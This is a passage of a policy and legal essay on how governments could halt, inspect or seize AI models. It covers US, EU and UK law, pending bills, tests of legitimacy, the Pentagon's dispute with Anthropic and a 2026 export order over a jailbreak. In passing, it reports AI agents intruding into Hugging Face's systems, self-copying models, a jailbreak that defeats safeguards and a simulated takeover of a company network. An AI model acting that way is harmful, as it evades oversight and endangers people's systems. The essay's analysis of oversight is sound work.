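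Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such disputes. He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries in labour disputes and had decided against it.

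In 1952, the Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Truman did not use it, and the government complained that the procedure was too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, so a president who seized an AI company under the Act today would have an even weaker case than Truman did. However, a clause in the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. The clause covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for military use, so a government would have to persuade a court that a model's weights, or access to the model, qualify.

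A court victory might come too late for an AI company. The steel companies got their mills back, but officials could copy a model's weights long before a court ruled. The company would need a judge to block the seizure within hours.

### Paying for what the government takes

Even if a statute authorized a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the AI companies without payment would therefore almost certainly fail in court. Buying Anthropic alone would cost about as much as two years of recent American military spending, at the $2 trillion valuation expected for its planned share sale. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in a case about raisins, that the rule protects movable goods as well as land, so a hobbyist would also be entitled to payment for his computers.

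Secret information can also count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use its pesticide research to judge rivals' products and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto said the research had cost more than $23.6 million. The Supreme Court held that the government could take trade secrets only if it paid for them. But the agency's use or disclosure of the data could count as a taking only if it broke a promise of confidentiality. That promise covered data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, but not data it submitted later, when it knew how the agency might use them.

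Congress could apply that distinction to AI, for example by announcing that any company wanting to sell a frontier model must let officials test the weights. A company that then applied for a licence would struggle to claim compensation for the testing. This reasoning is much weaker for a hobbyist who never asks to sell anything. It would also be hard to extend to a licence condition that made a company give up its only copy of the weights.

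Stopping a dangerous activity usually costs the government less than taking it over. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas shut down a brewery under its prohibition law without paying the owner. A company whose project was halted for a long time could still sue for its losses, and its case would be stronger if the government had little evidence of danger.

### Is a model speech?

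In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeal court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the licensing system violated the First Amendment, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to stop them. The court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government loosened its regulations before the rehearing.

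The ruling is therefore not binding, and even the judges who wrote it limited it to source code that people read, which nobody can do with billions of weights. In 2001 another appeal court held that a program for copying DVDs was speech, but that a judge could still forbid a website to post it because of what the program did. A court could uphold a law against publishing the weights of a model shown to be dangerous on similar grounds, but a law requiring a licence to publish any AI code would be much harder to defend.

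The First Amendment gives more protection to a hobbyist who wants to publish his work than to a company that only wants to keep running a model. In either case, a government will find it easier to defend an order to switch off a machine than an order not to disclose how it works.

### State laws and their thresholds

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

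New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315 likewise puts its main duties on large developers.

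California's and New York's laws give officials information that could support an order under another law, but no power to block a model or take its weights.

The hobbyist is far below both thresholds. His sixteen H100s would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning somebody else's model doesn't bring him under California's law either, because only the computing he does himself counts towards his total. Training a model like Grok 4 would take five times the compute threshold, but training one like DeepSeek-V3 would take only about a thirtieth of it, however dangerous the model was.

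### The European Union's power to recall a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model, and can ask for access to the source code. If necessary, it can tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

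The European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties on testing and security. A hobbyist with sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months but would need about 50 years to reach 10^25. Covenant-72B, the model that strangers trained together over the internet, took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so its organisers would probably have duties under the Act if they offered it in the EU.

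Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who adapts an existing model usually becomes responsible for it as a developer only if he uses more than a third of the original training compute. Reaching that limit for DeepSeek-V3 would take the hobbyist over five years. Within days, he could make a released model much better at hacking without coming near the limit.

The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and anything exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission would therefore have no clear power to intervene if a company trained a dangerous model and kept it in its data centre. A recall only withdraws the model from the European market and does not give the Commission the weights.

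### Britain's emergency powers

British ministers could act more forcefully than their American counterparts in an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations when an event under way or about to happen threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. These regulations can let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, and could apply to a hobbyist's computers as well as a data centre.

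Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they expire after 30 unless ministers make new ones. Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. An AI that is attacking hospitals would meet those conditions, but one that did worryingly well on a test would be unlikely to. The British government did not use the Act even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

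The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or reverse deals that give someone control of a sensitive business or asset, even when there is no emergency. In 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of a chip factory in Wales, and they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. The Manchester case shows that the law covers know-how as well as companies. But it applies only to deals, so ministers can't use it against a developer that builds a model and keeps it. The United States has a comparable system for foreign investment, with the same limitation.

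### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and have officials prepare options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This would only be a plan for Congress to consider. More immediately, the bill would bar developers using more than 10^26 FLOP from releasing a model without joining the programme, and would require them to hand over their code and weights on request. Those who disobeyed would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. A year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

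The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would place more duties on larger developers, and one sponsor says it covers only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way to shut them down.

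Three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, have been negotiating a separate bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, as of mid-September, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. They had not published a text by then either.

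The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled later that month, would go much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. A company that broke the ban could be forced to surrender its technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would also apply to individuals, including hobbyists, who could face up to 20 years in prison.

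Requiring destruction avoids one of the main dangers of government custody, because officials would have no right to use what they took. The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weakness, because prosecutors might argue that some existing models already qualify. According to a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the definition includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

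None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and need reintroducing. Democrats will then control both chambers, which they won in November. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the Frontier Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. But Democrats will have only 56 senators, and it takes 60 to end debate on most bills and 67 to override a veto. Trump has resisted strong federal oversight, and the process he set up in June 2026 for sharing models with the government before release is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

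### The legal basis for each step

Existing law gives governments far more power over the early steps of surrender than over the later ones, and more over companies than over hobbyists.

| Step | Company with a data centre | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | State laws and the EU AI Act already require it | No general duty |
| Inspection | The EU can test models on its market; American officials need consent, a defence-production purpose or evidence of a crime | Mainly consent or evidence of a crime |
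| Halt | Needs new law in the US; Britain could use emergency regulations | The same, unless he is committing a crime |
| Block on release | The EU can impose one in its own market; the US can mainly restrict exports | The EU rules rarely cover him, and a US order would face a free-speech challenge |
| Custody of the weights | By agreement; a forced transfer under the Defense Production Act would be open to challenge | Police can seize evidence; taking the weights for government use needs new law |
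| Direction | The US can put its own orders first but needs new law to run the project | Needs new law |
| Ownership | By agreement; otherwise new law and fair payment, apart from the narrow power to seize plants | Forfeiture after a crime; otherwise new law and fair payment |

The most useful addition to American law would be a power to order a short, reversible halt, with a prompt hearing before a judge. The Frontier Act already contains something close to this. But a law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP would miss a hobbyist who had fine-tuned an open-weight model into a capable hacking tool. Congress could let officials halt a project of any size if they showed a judge specific evidence that it was about to cause mass harm. This would cover the hobbyist's project without making every hobbyist register.

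## What makes a demand legitimate, and how did the demands of 2026 measure up?

A demand can be lawful without being legitimate. If Congress let officials halt any AI project they disliked, a halt ordered out of spite would be lawful, but the builder would have little moral reason to respect it. The duty to obey a democratic government covers only proper uses of its power, so a builder needs a way to tell a proper demand from an improper one.

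When a government restricts someone's rights, courts in Germany, Canada and much of Europe judge the restriction by a doctrine called proportionality. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. The jurist Fritz Fleiner put the idea more simply when he wrote that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons. Similarly, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

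### Nine tests

Officials should be able to name the law that authorizes their demand. Without such a law, a builder cannot tell an order from a bluff, and voters have had no say in whether officials should have the power. Officials' authority is weaker when they use a law far outside its original purpose, because the legislature that passed it never considered such a case.

Officials making a demand should also state their evidence. A builder who doesn't know what the government has found can't fix the fault or show that there isn't one, and often there won't be one, because most alarms about rare dangers are false. Officials must set out the evidence before they decide, because if they write down their reasons afterwards, they may only be defending what they have already done.

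A demand is necessary if the danger is serious and would probably remain without it. Ordering a hobbyist to delete an open-weight model that anyone can download achieves almost nothing, but ordering him to delete a more dangerous version he made himself could achieve a lot.

Officials should choose the least intrusive measure that would work. They shouldn't order a halt where an inspection is enough, or take the weights where a halt is enough. A warning letter is less intrusive than a halt, but it isn't a workable alternative if the builder has ignored the last three.

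Equal treatment means making the same demand of everyone who poses the same danger. It protects companies that criticise the government, and it also makes the demand more useful, because stopping one of ten companies with similar models removes little of the risk. Officials may still single out a company whose model is more dangerous than the rest.

The builder should normally get notice and a hearing before he loses anything important. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court said that the procedure a person is owed depends on what he stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what burden the safeguard would put on the government. A forced transfer of weights calls for a hearing first, because nobody can reverse it. A halt of a few days can often come before the hearing.

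Someone other than the official who made the demand should be able to cancel it. Independent review does little good if it takes a year, or if the judge has no technical adviser and must accept whatever the agency tells her. The procedure should also be usable without a lawyer, because a hobbyist may not be able to pay for one as a company can.

Compensation is fair when the public benefits at the expense of a builder who did nothing wrong. The government should pay for anything it takes for its own use, and for a long halt that turns out to have been a mistake. It shouldn't have to pay someone to stop endangering his neighbours. Officials who must pay for their mistakes also have a reason to check the evidence.

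Finally, the order should have an end date, so that officials must justify continuing it. An end date is a weak safeguard if renewal is easy. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, yet 45 years after Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran, presidents were still renewing it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a legislature should approve emergency powers by a simple majority at first, and by a larger majority each time it extended them, rising to 80%.

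Some of these tests matter more than others. Nobody should keep a dangerous model running just because the order to stop it has no expiry date. But if officials cite no clear law, show no evidence and allow no review, the builder has only their word that the danger exists.

### When there is no time and the evidence is secret

The most serious objection to these tests is that they could be too slow. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems for only three days, and a model copying itself onto other machines might do its damage within hours. The evidence may also be hard to share, because it could come from a spy or show how to get past a model's safeguards, which officials can't publish without teaching attackers to do the same.

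Urgency can justify holding a hearing later, but not skipping it. In 1908 the US Supreme Court ruled that Chicago health officials could destroy poultry they thought was rotten without first giving the cold-storage warehouse's owner the hearing he wanted, because he could sue afterwards and recover his losses if the food had been good. The same reasoning supports halting an AI project immediately. It gives much less support to copying the weights, because no later judgment could undo that.

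American surveillance law already lets the government act quickly and in secret. In an emergency the attorney general can authorise spying on a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. Congress could let officials halt an AI project overnight on the same terms. But the court usually hears only from the government, which is a serious weakness. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign.

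Britain deals with this weakness through special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue against the government on behalf of the person concerned. They normally can't discuss the evidence with him, so in some cases courts also require the government to tell him enough to answer the main allegations. In 2014 the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit offered a similar but weaker protection to a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and reply to it.

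At the very least, a judge should read the secret evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a bomber crash from the widows of men who died in it, though no judge had read the report. The report became public decades later. It contained evidence of poor maintenance and hardly anything about the secret equipment on board.

A large AI company often has staff with security clearance, so officials can show them much of the evidence. The agency and the company can also agree beforehand which test results would trigger a halt and whom to call. None of this is possible with a hobbyist whom officials have only just discovered, and warning him may give him time to hide a copy. Officials may have to seal his machines without notice, but they can still tell him why on the same day and bring him before a judge within a week.

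A few dangers may be too fast even for this. The legal scholar Oren Gross has argued that officials facing a real catastrophe should break the law, admit it openly, and let the public approve or punish them afterwards. This is more honest than pretending that an old statute covers the case. But a popular president could expect approval for almost anything, so the threat of public punishment is a much weaker check than review by a judge.

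### The Pentagon's terms for Claude

The first important test of these principles was a demand from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, the company's family of AI models, rather than to stop a project. Of the steps of surrender, this was closest to government direction, because officials would have decided what the model was for.

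The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The terms allowed the military to use it for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

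In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contracts from December until early March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote the existing surveillance laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

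On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A reasonable democratic argument for such a clause is that elected politicians and the courts decide what soldiers may do, and a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes a say in military policy that voters never gave it. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, rather than a private company, makes military decisions, but he disputed that Anthropic had to supply the tool for every decision the Pentagon might make.

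Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

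The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon and of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts on 9 March.

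### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin heard the California case. In March she temporarily blocked the government's orders, but she did not make the Pentagon use Claude. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* quotes her as saying the Pentagon could still move to other AI providers by lawful means. In August she made the block permanent.

Lin's order describes the government's evidence as slim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Michael mainly argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic because of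 the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it the hearing it was owed beforehand. She also found that the first statute covers sabotage by an adversary, not an open refusal to change a contract. The government conceded that it had made procedural errors. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers, and dismissed some claims against other agencies.

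She thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Claude as essential to national security, and afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here". This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a customer can value a product, worry about depending on it, and still hope for a deal. But it would be odd to pursue a deal with a supplier you believed was about to sabotage its software.

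The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon on the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed that harm against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran).

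On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review explains that the Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They read the definition as depending on what the company does, whatever its reasons. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

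Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Lin stressed that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Both descriptions can be true. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A commander may reasonably worry that the next version will refuse something important. That is a good reason to test each version and have a second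 supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not hear Anthropic's answer first.

The majority thought the missing hearing made no difference because it held that an earlier chance to respond would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This is the least convincing part of the ruling. By that reasoning, an official needs to listen less when he has firmly made up his mind, but that is when a hearing is most likely to expose a mistake.

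On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor. The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

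The upheld designation still applies to Pentagon work but not to the rest of the government. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael defended it on television on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development and asking who supplies his department if not weapons developers. The restrictions he described are broader than the two at issue in the negotiations. The article also reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

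Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate. Anthropic could afford the fight, and in November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the stock market. A small firm with one big government customer might have gone bankrupt before either court ruled.

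Congress may settle part of the dispute. In July a defence bill contained language that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for refusing contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second case began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, when the company received a US export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had advanced hacking abilities, and Anthropic had released it only to a more restricted group. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

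The order required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans while they were using the two models, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed available.

The government did not publish the details of its concern. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way to make the model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, had revealed only a few known software flaws, and produced nothing that other public models could not. It complied but called the order disproportionate and warned that the same standard would halt every frontier model release.

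Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check its account without the government's evidence. Officials might have had good reasons to withhold that evidence. A detailed description would have helped attackers reproduce the jailbreak, and an expert might have used a technique that exposed a few known flaws in a demonstration to find unknown ones. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had already completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. The new model was widely available, so each day of delay also gave attackers another day to use it.

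But these are mainly reasons to withhold the evidence from the public. The government had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and the company needed to know the technique to block it. Officials could have shown the evidence to Anthropic's cleared staff without telling anyone else.

The order also fitted the danger poorly. If the jailbreak helped people break into computers, an American criminal could use it as well as a foreign one, but the order would have let the American continue. It would also have locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards. Officials probably chose this form because export law gives them power over foreigners' access and little power over anybody else's. Anthropic switched off the models for everyone, which stopped American criminals from using them too but harmed its customers much more.

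It is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5 if the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5. The government may have had a separate reason, or the two models might share a weakness, in which case it would make sense to block the stronger one as a precaution.

Officials could have considered milder measures, such as giving Anthropic a day to block the jailbreak, making it switch off the model's hacking abilities, or having it suspend new customers while AISI or CAISI tried to reproduce the jailbreak. Whether any of these would have worked depends on how easily attackers could repeat the jailbreak. If it needed only a few lines of text, a complete shutdown may have been the only safe choice for the first few days.

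Access returned after about 18 days, which is short for a government restriction and suggests that the order did not become a pretext for keeping the models off the market. The short delay doesn't show that the order was justified, since Anthropic might have repaired a serious weakness or officials might have decided that the weakness was never serious. It is unclear what conditions, if any, the government attached to restoring access.

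### The two demands compared

The Pentagon needed little justification for asking for different contract terms and refusing to buy without them, since any customer may do that. Whether the government could impose the penalties that followed is a harder question, so the table applies the tests to those penalties.

| Test | Penalties on Anthropic, from February 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, June 2026 |
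|---|---|---|
| Authority in law | Disputed: one designation struck down, the other upheld 2–1 with a rehearing request pending | Export-control and national-security powers; no known court ruling |
| Stated evidence | A four-page memorandum, later than two of the three actions | No details published; Anthropic disputes what it understands the evidence to be |
| Necessity | Arguable for Pentagon work, weak for the rest of the government | Unknown: depends on how serious the jailbreak was |
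| Least intrusive measure | Failed by the ban on all business with contractors; arguable for removing Claude from Pentagon systems | Doubtful; unknown whether officials considered a repair first |
| Equal treatment | Same contract clause for every supplier, but a California finding that the penalties punished criticism | Only Anthropic; unknown whether rival models had the same weakness |
| Notice and hearing | Three days' warning of the threat, but no formal hearing on the designation | Immediate effect; unknown whether a hearing followed |
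| Independent review | Yes, by two courts | None known |
| Compensation | None known | None known |
| End date | None known | Unknown whether the order set one; access back after about 18 days |

The broadest penalties were the least legitimate. A ban on using Claude in weapons work has at least some connection to the fear that Claude might refuse military tasks. Hegseth's order that contractors must not do any business with Anthropic has none, because an aircraft manufacturer that uses Claude to answer customers' emails poses no such risk. The Pentagon could have cancelled its contract and given Anthropic a month to respond before excluding Claude from its contractors' military products. Removing Claude gradually was sensible, since pulling software out of military systems overnight could have caused harm of its own. But officials were willing to wait up to 180 days for the removal, which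 left plenty of time for a hearing despite the claim of urgency.

The June order was closer to a legitimate emergency measure, because a short halt to a newly released model should sometimes come before a hearing. Its main defect is that outsiders can check so little about it. The Pentagon's penalties have been in dispute for much longer, but two courts examined the reasons for them, and the public can read the rulings.

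The government could have issued a better order on Fable 5 without delaying the shutdown. It would have given Anthropic's cleared staff the technical evidence on the first day and taken the order to a judge within a week. The order would have lapsed after perhaps two weeks unless the judge extended it. When it ended, the government could have published a short explanation without describing the jailbreak.

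Anthropic also responded differently to the two demands. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in ways it thought were unsafe, but in June it obeyed a demand to halt that it thought was wrong. This is consistent with treating a duty to stop as stronger than a duty to help. The courts did not have to decide whether the refusal was morally right. Someone can agree with Hegseth about military policy and still think he punished the company unfairly.

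### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration then tried agreement instead. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

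The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Since nobody has to sign, it needs no statute or compensation. But it gives the public little to rely on, because a company that breaks its word faces no set penalty and other developers never promised anything. The companies also don't negotiate as equals with a government that had tried to exclude Anthropic from all federal business seven months earlier. That makes Anthropic's signature weaker evidence that the terms are fair, though it doesn't mean the company signed out of fear.

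Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. At its first meeting the following week, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the force discussed how to carry out the Accord and asked the president's science advisers to study cyber attacks on infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of the models.

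The White House has released little detail about the Super Intelligence Force's powers. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so the report is due in early February 2027 if the count began on the day of the announcement. Its known job is to coordinate agencies and make recommendations, including on whether AI companies should have to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get past their safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes nothing that gives it the power to halt a project or seize a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked authority from Congress.

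Clayton nevertheless describes the task force as a "cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He says officials immediately told the company to help those affected, repair its systems and prevent a repeat. The request was sensible, and Anthropic had good reason to agree, but Clayton cited no legal power for it. If a company refused such an instruction, nobody could say in advance what the government was allowed to do next or who would hear an appeal.

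The Force's membership is a further problem for independent review. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, is one of the Force's three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member. They may have useful experience, but they should not judge whether Anthropic has kept its promises while their own department is fighting the company in court.

Neither the Accord nor the Force was designed with hobbyists in mind. The Justice Department's task force, the department's main contact with the Force, is the part of the administration's plan most likely to affect them. Its founding memorandum lists individuals who use AI for fraud or other crimes among its concerns, according to the National Law Review. A hobbyist it prosecuted would at least have a named law, stated charges and a judge. Anthropic is not known to have received all three in June.

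## How could a government find a project that nobody has declared?

A company's data centre is easy to find, because it can use as much electricity as a town and hundreds of people know about it. A hobbyist with sixteen chips uses about as much electricity as a restaurant, and he may be the only person who knows what he is doing. Most detection methods stop working somewhere between these two sizes.

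### Sales records and registries

Chips are the easiest part of a project to trace. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A trained model is very hard to detect because running a single copy takes so little computing power.

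In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report every sale or move. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. American law does not require a registry for chips that stay in the country.

A government could learn a good deal from ordinary business records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are traceable too, but that about a million may be unaccounted for. A government that knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it had looked only for the largest sites.

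A registry could in principle cover every new chip, down to a single H100. It would miss chips sold before it began unless their owners reported them. It would also miss hobbyists using gaming cards unless the government registered those too, and people own many millions of them.

### Location checks

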